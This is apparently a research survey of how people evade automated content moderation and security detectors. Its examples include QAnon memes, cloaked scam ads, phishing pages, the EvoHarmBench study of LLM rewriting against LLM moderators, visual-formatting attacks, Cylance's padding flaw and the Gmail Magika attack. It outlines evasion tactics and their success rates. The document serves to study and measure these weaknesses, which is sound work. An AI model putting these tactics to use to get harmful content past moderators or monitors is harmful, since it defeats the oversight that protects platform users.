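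YouTube objected that Adalytics couldn't tell which videos the copyright owners had allowed. The objection is serious because owners let about 90% of the 2.2 billion videos that YouTube flagged in 2024 stay up. Adalytics and the Times gave YouTube 200 videos to check, most of them full-length films, but the company wouldn't say how many had permission. Permission could explain why an ordinary copy stayed online, but not why somebody had reversed the picture. The Times doesn't say how many of the 9,000 videos had alterations like this.

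### QAnon and Facebook's meme reader

There is unusually direct evidence that followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, tried to evade Facebook's moderation software. In 2018 Facebook published details of Rosetta, which extracts the words from images and passes them to a neural network to interpret. Facebook used it to look for hate speech and debunked hoaxes in about a billion images and videos a day. "Q", the anonymous figure whose cryptic posts the followers interpreted, linked to news articles about Rosetta. Followers then made memes with obscured, distorted or backwards lettering, according to Wired's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook’s Meme-Reading AI*.

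The followers wanted to spread their message, so they had a motive even with no prospect of money. The lettering was a response to a particular piece of software, and people could still read the lettering with a little effort. Its makers evidently expected Facebook's software, rather than its human moderators, to check it. Facebook's disclosure prompted the attempt, which helps explain why platforms prefer to keep such details secret.

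The case shows that people had a motive to evade Rosetta and tried to, but Wired couldn't establish whether any of the memes fooled it, or how seriously anyone had tested them. Many of the known examples came from 8chan, where Rosetta wasn't in use. Facebook also didn't restrict QAnon groups until August 2020, so some of the memes may not have broken any rule in 2018.

Administrators of QAnon pages began writing "Cue" instead of "Q" almost immediately after the 2020 restrictions, according to The Markup's *Targeting Trump Fans, QAnon Ad Slips Through Facebook’s Filters* (2020), which cites the New York Times. The timing strongly suggests that they changed the spelling to evade the restrictions.

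### Advertisements that got past review

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, a Hong Kong company that it said was behind CrushAI, a group of "nudify" apps that make fake nude images of real people. According to Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), the company had tried several times to get around ad review after Meta repeatedly removed its ads. Over 8,000 of the ads appeared in two weeks (Thubron, *Meta sues maker of Crush AI nudify app*). The news site 404 Media had already found that CrushAI bought ads through multiple fake Facebook profiles, according to Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025).

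Meta is an interested party, but 404 Media found the advertisements independently. The repeated attempts after removals are good evidence of intent, as are the Roblox messages that users reworded right after a block. The fake profiles are evidence of a different tactic, which helps an advertiser keep running the same advertisement after account bans.

Meta described how nudify advertisers in general alter their advertisements, but didn't say which of these methods Joy Timeline had used. Some advertisers choose harmless pictures so that the nudity detector has nothing to flag, and others register new web addresses when Meta blocks the old ones. An advertisement can succeed without nudity because it needs only a working link and enough of a hint to make people follow it. Meta responded by building a detector for these advertisements that doesn't depend on nudity.

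Meta (2026) also sued Lý Văn Lâm, an advertiser based in Vietnam, for cloaking. The web page behind a cloaked advertisement shows harmless content to the platform's review system and different content to customers. According to Meta, these advertisements offered heavily discounted goods from brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey. Customers then entered their card details, never received the goods, and found recurring charges on their cards.

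Most disguises are limited because they also change what customers see. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model, for example, loses sales by distorting a message. Cloaking avoids this problem because customers still see the undistorted page. Cloaking is also strong evidence of intent, because there is no obvious innocent reason to show the reviewer a different page.

On the same day, Meta sued advertisers in Brazil and China over fake celebrity endorsements. Scammers use such endorsements to deceive customers, so the endorsements alone don't show an attempt to deceive the review system. Meta had also recently sent warning letters to eight former business partners for offering services that helped clients evade enforcement, such as renting out trusted accounts. Evasion had apparently become common enough for people to sell it as a service.

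However, many scam advertisements may not have needed a disguise. Reuters obtained internal Meta documents for its late 2025 investigations, which appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and it let likely scammers below that threshold keep advertising at a higher price. According to a December 2024 document, users saw an estimated 15 billion advertisements a day that showed clear signs of fraud.

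Meta also gave some accounts special protection. It sold most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, and when software flagged an advertisement from one of their accounts, Meta left it up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days. The reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the system in November 2025. He told intermediaries that he wanted to run banned advertisements and paid $30 or less for each account. His advertisements openly promoted an investment with an absurd return of 10% a week, and more than 20,000 people saw them.

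Some of the other advertisements didn't violate Meta's rules as the company interpreted them. When police in Singapore sent it 146 examples of scams, its staff decided that only 23% broke the letter of its policies. The documents also contain evidence of evasion, as a consultancy that Meta had hired found Chinese firms selling tools that made fraudulent advertisements look innocuous. Meta told Reuters that the documents presented a selective view, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

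Two governments have since sued Meta over scam advertising. Santa Clara County in California accused it in May 2026 of facilitating the scams, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a statement from BLB&G, one of the law firms representing the county. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case, according to Washenko's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* (2026). The county cites the same figure as Meta's own documents, 15 billion scam advertisements a day, so its case doesn't provide a second count. In its own lawsuits, Meta blames advertisers who trick its review, while the governments blame Meta for tolerating them. Both explanations may be right for different advertisements, but nobody has published how many fall under each.

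### From single cases to rates

A single well-documented case can show that somebody had a motive to evade a system and succeeded, but not how often this happens, because reported cases usually leave out failed attempts, as the field studies do. Facebook's Christchurch figures do include blocked uploads, but they describe one of the most notorious videos ever posted, on a day when many people were looking for it.

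The cases that become public aren't a representative sample either. The news covers strange disguises, such as a film playing in a virtual dance studio, but usually not a film that was slightly cropped. Platforms also choose which advertisers to sue. Meta's announcement in February 2026 covered four scam operations, while the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in roughly the first ten months of 2025. Neither number measures the share of scammers who used a disguise. YouTube said in 2016 that abuse of Content ID was rare, but it could count only the abuse it had noticed.

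These cases are more informative about how enforcement affects the choice of disguise. A person would recognise a mirrored film at once, so whoever mirrored it must have expected software to check it. But that software, like the software that checked most of the Christchurch copies, matched uploads against known material. The clearest attempts to get past a model that judges new material are the QAnon memes and the nudify advertisements with harmless pictures. Cloaking could deceive a human reviewer as well as a classifier.

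## Controlled attacks on moderation systems

Reported cases show that people try to get past moderation, but they seldom show how well a disguise works, because outsiders don't see the failed attempts or know which system let a post through. Researchers who attack a system themselves can record every attempt and so measure how easy evasion is. But even an attack that always succeeds doesn't show that anyone else wants to use it, because the researchers supplied the motive themselves.

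### Google's Perspective since 2017

Google's Jigsaw unit released the toxicity scorer Perspective in 2017. Soon afterwards, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues at the University of Washington showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that misspelling abusive words, or putting punctuation inside them, could sharply lower a comment's score while leaving the insults recognisable to readers.

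Misspellings work against many language models because the models divide text into a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and an altered word breaks up into fragments that carry little of its meaning. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, described a model that reads individual characters instead and learns which groups of them matter. They tested it on English comments in which they had replaced up to half the letters with lookalikes. Every model got worse as they replaced more letters, but the new one did best at every level. After extra training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced, it recovered all the accuracy it had lost. Jigsaw first released the new model only for ten languages that Perspective hadn't covered before, and left the languages it already served unchanged.

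In June 2026 Yang and colleagues tested Perspective again. Three older attack programs, which change letters or swap words, got about a third of harmful texts past it. The programs may have made little difference, because Perspective had missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered texts, depending on the category. Under a newer attack, which relies on how the text looks, Perspective caught less than 6% of harmful texts in every category.

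Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Large language models are taking over this work, and recent experiments have mostly attacked those models.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Alibaba and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests language models against an attacker who learns from each rejection. The researchers collected posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them, and had a language model pick out those that seemed deliberately disguised. Professional moderators then recorded which rule each post broke, what it meant in plain words and how its writer had disguised it. This produced 5,002 posts in five categories: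 advertising that draws users off the platform, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises. The simulated attacker looks for one rewriting strategy that works across a whole cluster, as a spammer would want a disguise to work for more than one message.

In each round, one language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current strategy. The moderator under test blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a short reason. A second model compares the rewrite with the original and scores how much of the harmful meaning remains. A third reads all the results, works out what went wrong and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp played all three attacking roles.

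For a cluster of n posts, the score of a strategy is:

*score = (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₙcₙ) / n*

b is 1 if the moderator passes the rewritten post and 0 if it blocks it, and c runs from 0 to 1 according to how recognisable the harmful meaning still is. Because the formula multiplies b by c, a rewrite scores 0 if the moderator blocks it, and close to 0 if it passes only because the harmful meaning is gone. For example, if a cluster has four posts, and three rewrites pass with c at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 while the moderator blocks the fourth, the score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 4, or about 0.43.

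The published success rates use a simpler count, in which a rewrite succeeds if it passes and its c is at least 0.5. In the example, two of the four succeed, so the rate is 50%. The researchers also submitted each original post once to see how many the same moderators would miss.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Successful rewrites after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
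| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

People had already disguised the posts in the middle column well enough to fool a platform, so the comparison shows what machine rewriting adds to a human disguise. In one cluster of advertisements for gambling sites, the seven moderators caught every original but missed an average of 86% of the rewrites. Success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker short of time could stop early.

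Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography and 89.8% for gambling and fraud. This may be partly because an advertisement can still work when reduced to a hint and contact details, while an insult loses its effect if it becomes too indirect.

Smaller models did even worse. The researchers tested three open models before and after extra safety training on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. The attacker's success rate averaged 91.2% across all six versions. The extra training lowered it from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model but raised it slightly for the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. Training on ordinary moderation data evidently gives little protection against an attacker who adapts. Training on the attacker's rewrites might have helped more, but the researchers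 didn't try it.

### How far to trust the 80%

The score depends on a language model classifying each rewrite as still harmful or not, so the researchers had people check 438 rewrites that had passed. Of the 272 that the model had classified as harmful, people agreed on 228. Of the 166 that it had classified as harmless, people judged 128 to be still harmful. The researchers conclude that their success rates are lower bounds.

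That doesn't quite follow, because the model made mistakes in both directions. If the same error rates held for the seven leading moderators, the true figure would be between 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the remaining rewrites had passed. The attack clearly works most of the time, but 80.3% could be too high.

For advertising, the researchers told the moderators to block a post only on clear evidence, such as explicit contact details, and to pass doubtful ones. The moderators had the same instructions for the originals and the rewrites, so leniency can't account for the whole rise. Stricter instructions might have lowered both columns, but they would also have caused more false positives, which *EvoHarmBench* doesn't measure.

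The attack's success depended more on the rewriter than on the moderator. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time when DeepSeek did the rewriting, 39.9% when Qwen3-32B did, and 12.3% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 mostly refused, returned a warning, or wrote a post that followed the rules. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the original posts, so twelve rounds of rewriting with Qwen3-32B barely improved the attacker's chances, and rewriting with GPT-5.5 reduced them.

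The 80.3% figure therefore depends on how well DeepSeek rewrote content and how often it complied, as well as on the moderators' weakness. A real attacker could choose whichever rewriter worked best, but would first have to find one that would comply.

### Text that people read and models miss

Yang and colleagues asked whether moderation software would miss a message that was obvious to people. They placed short harmful messages inside long, harmless reviews and used layout and formatting to make the harmful words stand out. Moderation models usually receive only the sequence of words and characters, so they don't get many of the visual cues that let a person spot the message.

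The researchers began with 108 combinations of layout and formatting. In the first round, 120 people looked at pairs of disguised texts and chose the one whose harmful message was easier to recognise. This reduced the list to 21. In the second round, 250 people read texts disguised in those 21 ways, said whether they had noticed anything harmful, and typed out what they had seen. The researchers checked the typed answers because some people who claimed to have recognised the message had only copied words from the survey question. After this correction, people fully recognised the message 80% of the time on average, and between 72% and 92% depending on the combination.

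They then tried the combination with the highest recognition rate, 92%, on ten moderation systems, allowing the attacker one attempt per message. The ranges below cover five categories of harm, and the table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Plain messages caught | Disguised messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 78–97% | 0–5% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
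| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |

When the attacker could try up to three combinations, detection fell below 1%, and at least 86% of people could still recognise the message.

Much of this effect comes from the harmless text. Mixing a harmful message into a review was enough to get it past Perspective about 70% of the time, and the best formatting raised this to 99%. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words when Dalvi and colleagues modelled them in 2004. Formatting mainly helps readers notice the message, which they might otherwise miss among the padding.

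These participants knew they were looking for harmful language, so people scrolling through a real feed would probably notice less. But the participants weren't just guessing. When the researchers showed another 247 people only harmless texts, about 3% of the answers reported something harmful.

The study measured whether people saw the harmful words, not whether anyone would be frightened, persuaded or willing to pay. Recognition is also a lenient test of whether the payload survives. A harasser may be satisfied if the victim can make out a threat inside a hotel review, but an advertiser needs customers who will act on the message.

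The researchers attacked systems that developers can rent or download, not live platforms, which may strip out formatting or combine several checks. The general language models among them, such as GPT-4o, are also older than those in *EvoHarmBench*. The results show a weakness that many text moderation systems share, but they don't measure how often exploiting it would get a post onto Facebook or TikTok.

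### Larger models are not reliably harder to fool

In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) tested whether evasion works only because moderation models are too small, in which case platforms could wait for better ones. They ran eight attack programs against four misinformation classifiers, ranging from a network with about a million adjustable parameters to Gemma 7B, a language model with seven billion. The classifiers had to recognise politically biased news, propaganda, false claims and rumours.

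Their measure of a successful attack, like the one in *EvoHarmBench*, multiplies its parts together:

*score = changed decision (0 or 1) × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling*

The smallest network was clearly the easiest to fool. Among the others, greater size didn't consistently make a network harder to fool. Gemma 7B checked facts more accurately than the much smaller BERT, but the best attack on Gemma scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. On biased news, however, Gemma 7B was the hardest of the four to attack.

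Yang and colleagues report a similar result. Four older BERT-type classifiers still caught 15–20% of the visually disguised messages after one attempt, while eight of the ten systems in their main test caught less than 6% in every category. The older models missed about a third of the plain messages, so they weren't better moderators overall. But accuracy on ordinary text is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles text designed to fool it.

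The spelling term makes Przybyła and colleagues' score stricter than most evasion requires, because readers may not care how much the wording has changed. The score can also be too generous. The researchers read 80 of the highest-scoring examples, all from attacks on the weakest classifier, and in about one in six the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. If an attack turns a false claim into a true one, the text that gets through is no longer misinformation.

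### Image classifiers and perceptual hashes

Image classifiers have the same weakness. Debenedetti and colleagues evaded a commercial detector of sexual and other unsuitable images with 2.2 times fewer flagged submissions than an earlier version of the same attack needed. *Exploring the Vulnerability of the State-of-the-Art Content Moderation Image Classifiers* describes attacks on several commercial pornography detectors. The attacks use changes that leave the picture's content intact, and the paper says the researcher reported the weaknesses to the platforms. Evaders may not need such sophisticated attacks, since the simple transformations in *Old Tricks, New Models* also worked.

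Anyone who has perceptual hashing software can measure on their own computer how far a change moves a picture's hash, without submitting anything. The attack on average hashing in the ad-blocking study worked every time.

Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye tested several hashing methods on a much larger scale in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022). They were studying proposals to scan pictures on people's phones before an encrypted messaging service sends them. They could alter more than 99.9% of images to avoid a match while preserving what the images showed. A system can accept looser matches, but they estimated that loosening them enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day.

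Results from controlled attacks can differ greatly from what happens in ordinary use. Of the copies of the Christchurch video that Facebook found, it blocked about four in five at upload, although a determined attacker with the right software might have got nearly any copy through. Most uploaders were probably just sharing whatever version they had.

### Feedback in the laboratory and on a platform

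Experiments differ in how much they tell the attacker after each attempt, and how many attempts they allow.

| Experiment | What the attacker learns | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *EvoHarmBench* | The decision and the moderator's reasons | Twelve rounds per cluster |
| Przybyła and colleagues | The decision and a numerical score | No limit |
| Yang and colleagues | The decision | One to three per message |
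| Debenedetti and colleagues | The decision | No fixed limit, often thousands per image |

Platforms rarely give such clear answers. They may say which policy a post broke, but not which words triggered the decision or how close the score was to the threshold. Decisions can also arrive late. A post may stay up because the classifier missed it, because it is waiting for a reviewer, or because the platform allows it. It may come down because another user reported it. An attacker who assumes the classifier decided every outcome will sometimes misjudge what evades it.

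Przybyła and colleagues admit that unlimited attempts and visible scores are unrealistic for today's platforms. Their attacks used both heavily. The most successful program against biased news changed 90% of the decisions but needed an average of 910 queries per article. For single sentences of propaganda, the same program changed 72% of decisions with about 76 queries each, which would still be a lot of rejected posts for one account.

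Debenedetti and colleagues measured how many queries existing attacks needed to alter an ordinary photograph so that an image classifier would mislabel it, treating the photograph's correct category as if it were banned. The most efficient attack needed a median of 328 queries, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. A widely used alternative needed 3,591, with 1,789 flagged. If a platform closed an account after ten violations, the first attack would use up about 25 accounts per image and the second about 180.

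An attacker can get fewer posts flagged by approaching the classifier's boundary cautiously from the permitted side, but this takes many more permitted posts. Salmani and colleagues calculate that one such attack makes about a million permitted queries for every hundred flagged ones. At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, that would take about 400 accounts one day, or one account more than a year. Their own method balances the burden of flagged posts against that of permitted ones and lowers the total by up to 40% in some settings, but experimenting on a live platform would still be inconvenient.

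*EvoHarmBench* would have the same difficulty. Twelve rounds on a cluster of 25 posts require about 300 submissions, many of which the moderator blocks. That might not matter in Roblox's chat, but it would matter to a seller with a valuable account.

Some attackers can get good feedback without risk. The spammer in Lowd and Meek's study, for example, sends test messages to a private account. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends that study's results from linear filters to a broader family of classifiers.

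For posts, the attacker can practise on a different model. *EvoHarmBench* took rewrites developed against one of three leading moderators and submitted them once, unchanged, to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72–77% of the same samples against the moderators they were designed for. Someone could therefore test hundreds of drafts on a rented language model and post only the finished version, and the platform would never see the rejected drafts. The success rate on a real platform could be lower, because its system may differ more from the rented model than these three moderators differ from one another.

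Poor feedback hinders attacks least when they need few attempts. The visual disguises that Yang and colleagues tested usually worked on the first try, so even an account with only one violation to spare could use one.

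## Evidence from phishing, malware and intrusion detection

A phisher earns nothing from a fake login page that software blocks, and a malware author gains nothing from a file that never reaches its target, so both have a clear reason to evade detectors. Neither has the innocent explanations available to a sex educator who writes "seggs" instead of "sex". Someone who copies a bank's website means to deceive people, but it is harder to tell whether they also altered the copy to deceive software.

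### Phishing pages that a detector couldn't place

Many of the strongest laboratory attacks use gradients, which show how much each small change to an input would raise or lower a model's score. Computing them requires access to the model's internals or a good copy of the model. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry said that real attackers just guess instead. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence on this claim.

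They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no case that they could trace to adversarial examples or gradients. By adversarial examples they seem to have meant the kind that researchers produce, because any disguised spam would count in the wider sense. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a crime from another catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, that fits the wider sense. In 2018, two fraudsters in China turned photographs of real people into moving faces, used them to pass a tax system's facial-recognition check, and issued fake invoices through a shell company. The fraudsters had a financial motive and didn't need gradients, since they could apparently keep trying without penalty.

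Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, about 9,000 samples scored so close to the detector's decision boundary that experts had to check them by hand.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial phishing detector that compares each website with the genuine sites of well-known brands. If a site closely resembles PayPal's without being genuine, the detector treats it as phishing. If it resembles no known brand, the detector lets it through. Sites in between go to human analysts for review. A phisher therefore has to make a page that looks enough like PayPal's to convince a customer, but not enough to trigger the detector.

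Later papers call the 9,000 samples "evasions" or false negatives, which is too strong, because the detector hadn't classified them as safe and analysts were going to review them. If the detector worked like the one Draganovic and colleagues describe, samples it missed completely never entered the analysts' queue, because it would have classified them as harmless.

The vast majority of the 9,000 were unlike anything in the training data. Some phishers may have designed them that way, but others may simply have imitated a brand or page that the company hadn't collected. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a small subset of the rest, and two researchers tried to work out how each of 100 pages had avoided a clear match. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, who later reused these pages in their test of how people judge phishing sites, reproduce the results. The most common changes were these:

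| Change | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Some pages combined several changes. None of them requires knowledge of the model, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that people have known about such techniques for decades.

Even these 100 pages may not all be deliberate evasion. Yuan and colleagues note that only the phisher could confirm why a logo was blurry. They also had no access to the detector, so they couldn't check whether the blur had lowered the score. A careless phisher might have enlarged a small logo without thinking about the software. A bad imitation is harder for software to match but easier for a person to recognise as fake, so carelessness would also explain why the study's participants spotted these pages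 more easily than ordinary phishing pages.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless think the pages suggest that phishers are adapting to machine learning, while Apruzzese and colleagues think they suggest that phishers keep to simple methods. Both could be right, because phishers can use simple methods to adapt to machine learning.

Most of the phishing pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from a security company were poorly made. The researchers showed some good and bad ones to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. The best pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, so a phisher doesn't always have to make a page much less convincing to avoid an automatic block.

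Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, found the same kinds of change in a much larger collection. They tested seven detectors using more than 451,000 phishing websites from July 2021 to July 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Phishers had removed logos, changed their colours, or left out the login form that some detectors look for, and one page had Facebook's name in capitals.

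But the detectors also relied on fixed lists of brand images, and companies redesign their logos and websites. A phisher who copies a new logo may get past a detector whose list has only the old one, without trying to evade it. The 6,000 failures, like the 9,000 uncertain samples, are therefore an upper limit on deliberate evasion among the pages examined.

### Expertise, queries and the cheapest attack

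In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their expertise.

The winners used about half as many queries, but a phisher with little time might have preferred the other team's method. Submission times are only a rough guide to effort, because the winners may have started late. Still, the contest shows that query counts leave out the time an attacker spends thinking. Someone who knows how phishing pages work can save hundreds of queries by spending an afternoon planning the attack.

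Researchers have mostly ignored the money and effort needed to attack machine learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on such attacks published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Phishers' use of simple tricks supports the argument from incentives. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer uses the easiest disguise that works. If blurring a logo gets a page through often enough, the phisher has no reason to compute gradients. The phishing evidence therefore fits a strong motive to evade detectors, but it counts against the idea that evaders typically use the methods in research papers.

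This could change with campaign size. Suppose a phishing page earns $500 if it gets through. A blurred logo costs $1 and works 30% of the time, while a computed disguise costs $200 to develop and works 60% of the time.

| | Blurred logo | Computed disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from one page | $149 | $100 |
| Expected gain from ten pages | $1,490 | $2,800 |

A phisher with only one page is better off blurring the logo, but the computed disguise becomes the better choice if it can be reused on ten pages, because it has to be developed only once. It would also become more attractive if a detector learned to recognise blurred logos.

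Attacks may not stay simple, but their current simplicity affects what companies prepare for. Apruzzese and colleagues say that security practitioners haven't made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority, because the attackers they see use simple tactics.

### Cylance and the "good word" attack

Malware detection offers clearer examples of attacks on a model, but researchers carried out the best-documented ones. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazi and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced a way past Cylance's antivirus software, which used machine learning to judge files. They had studied the product and found that it strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. When they added the same text from the game to a sample of 384 malicious files, leaving the malicious code in place, the software rated nearly 90% of them harmless.

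The researchers thought Cylance had introduced this preference to stop the software from blocking legitimate programs. If so, its attempt to reduce false positives had created a new way for malware to go undetected.

Spammers had long exploited a similar weakness by padding their messages with ordinary words, a technique Lowd and Meek called the good word attack in 2005. In both cases the attacker leaves the payload unchanged and surrounds it with harmless material.

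Padding has fewer drawbacks for malware authors than for spammers. Recipients may notice the padding in spam and lose interest, but extra text doesn't stop malicious code from running, so malware authors can add as much as they need. Cylance's customers also ran its software on their own machines, where anyone with a copy could study it.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes two other cases in which researchers learned from a detector's responses. Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it checked. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent it many messages, used the scores to train a copy of the model, and then designed messages that got past the original. Kaspersky's researchers used the same general approach against the company's own malware detector.

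Someone who makes a living from spam or malware would have had good reason to do all three things. The cases show that all three were possible, but the people who did them were paid to find weaknesses.

### An attack on Gmail's malware scanning

The most detailed study of a system in real use, published in October 2025, looked at Gmail. Gmail checks attachments in stages because running every scanner on every file would be slow and expensive. It first does a quick search for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools used for this sorting is Magika, a neural network that Google had released to the public.

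Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, the model Gmail uses to identify file types, instead of the malware scanners. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the PDF scanner would never receive it. Gmail used the same version of the model that Google had published, so the researchers had white-box access and could compute gradients.

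Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, even if the file is several megabytes long. When the researchers ignored whether an altered file would still work, changing five bytes was enough to fool the model about 90% of the time. They then changed only parts of a file that don't affect what it does, such as comments, so that the payload would survive. With that restriction, changing 13 bytes was enough 90% of the time in seven common file formats.

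The 90% refers to Magika's mistakes about file types, not to the share of malware that reached an inbox. To test the whole system, the researchers sent a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and it arrived. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, and they also had to get round Gmail's other checks on file types. The PDF arrived in a form that some computers wouldn't be able to open.

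Nasr and colleagues agree that real attackers seldom use gradients, because something easier usually works, but they present Gmail as an exception. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner takes a lot of work, so an attacker might find it easier to fool the sorting software. This gives attackers a practical reason to use a laboratory method on a real product, and researchers had long had trouble finding such a reason. Nicholas Carlini, one of the study's authors, had asked in 2021 whether anyone had found a real attack yet.

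The small number of changed bytes shows how fragile the model was, but an attacker wouldn't need to limit the changes. As Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as dangerous if it still works.

Google has since changed the system. Retraining a private version of the model cut the success rate of an attack designed on one copy to 35% with ten changed bytes, but an attacker could restore much of that success by training several copies. Gmail adopted a version that scrambles each input with a secret key before the model processes it, which makes the public model much less useful for designing attacks on the private one. Against this version, an attacker with 512 substitute models succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. An attacker who could target the private model directly would do better.

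The study doesn't report any criminal using this weakness. According to Google, Magika's greater accuracy allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. Adding the model therefore gave malware authors one new way to evade detection but made other ways harder, and nobody has measured the net effect on how much malware reaches Gmail's users.

### Why network intrusion detection is harder to evade

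An intrusion detection system sends alerts to the network's administrators, and the intruder doesn't normally see them. An intruder who alters some traffic and sees no response can't tell whether the change worked or an administrator is already investigating, whereas a spammer can test changes by sending messages to a private account.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a study they first released in 2023, set out the other difficulties. A model of this kind usually works from measurements of the traffic, such as the number of packets, their sizes and the time between them. Many laboratory attacks change these measurements directly, but a real intruder can only change the traffic and hope that the measurements change in the right way.

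The measurements also depend on one another, so an intruder can't, for example, make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between packets. Some measurements describe the replies from the target's computer, which the intruder doesn't control. Receiving computers discard packets with faulty headers, and altering the contents of a packet can stop the attack inside it from working. Because an intruder has to keep both the connection and the attack working, far fewer changes are available than to a pirate who puts a border around a video of a boxing match.

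elShehaby and Matrawy consider three kinds of attack more practical. The intruder can pad the traffic at random, without knowing anything about the model. They can look for indirect signs of how the detector is responding, such as delays. Or they can train a substitute model on similar traffic and design the disguise for that. Each has a drawback. Random padding may make the traffic easier to detect. Delays have many causes, and watching them for a long time increases the risk of discovery. The substitute-model study they discuss assumed that the intruder had half of the target's training data.

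Frequent retraining also makes evasion harder for an intruder. elShehaby and Matrawy gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of three detection models, and the attack sharply reduced their accuracy. They then retrained the models on another day's traffic and repeated the attack using knowledge of the old versions. All three returned to over 90% accuracy, although the new training data contained no examples of the attack.

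elShehaby and Matrawy compared about 2,200 versions of a detector in a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026). Small networks with about 30 measurements as input resisted gradient attacks better than larger networks, including those trained on examples of such attacks. They call gradient attacks "not particularly practical" in this field and suggest that simple, blind changes are the most practical kind of attack.

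Both papers may overstate how safe defenders are. Their experiments test only gradient attacks, and phishers' behaviour suggests that criminals wouldn't choose these. A model that resists gradient attacks could still miss traffic with random padding. elShehaby and Matrawy write that the three practical approaches "could potentially be lethal", even though they call evasion impractical in their title.

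In the retraining experiment, the attacker never updated the attack. An intruder who stays in a network for months could try again after each change, though they would still struggle to see what had worked. The experiment also covered only three days of traffic from a 2018 dataset.

The second paper attributes part of its result to a design choice that hides the gradients an attacker would follow. This is another warning sign, because *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* cites earlier research in which attackers easily got round defences that worked this way. The small networks may therefore have resisted these particular attack programs better without being much harder to fool in general.

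Some intruders may also be able to practise evading a detection system on their own copy. Many organisations buy their systems, and an attacker could buy the same product, just as researchers were able to study Cylance's. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that each customer sets up the product differently, which would make the practice less useful but not worthless.

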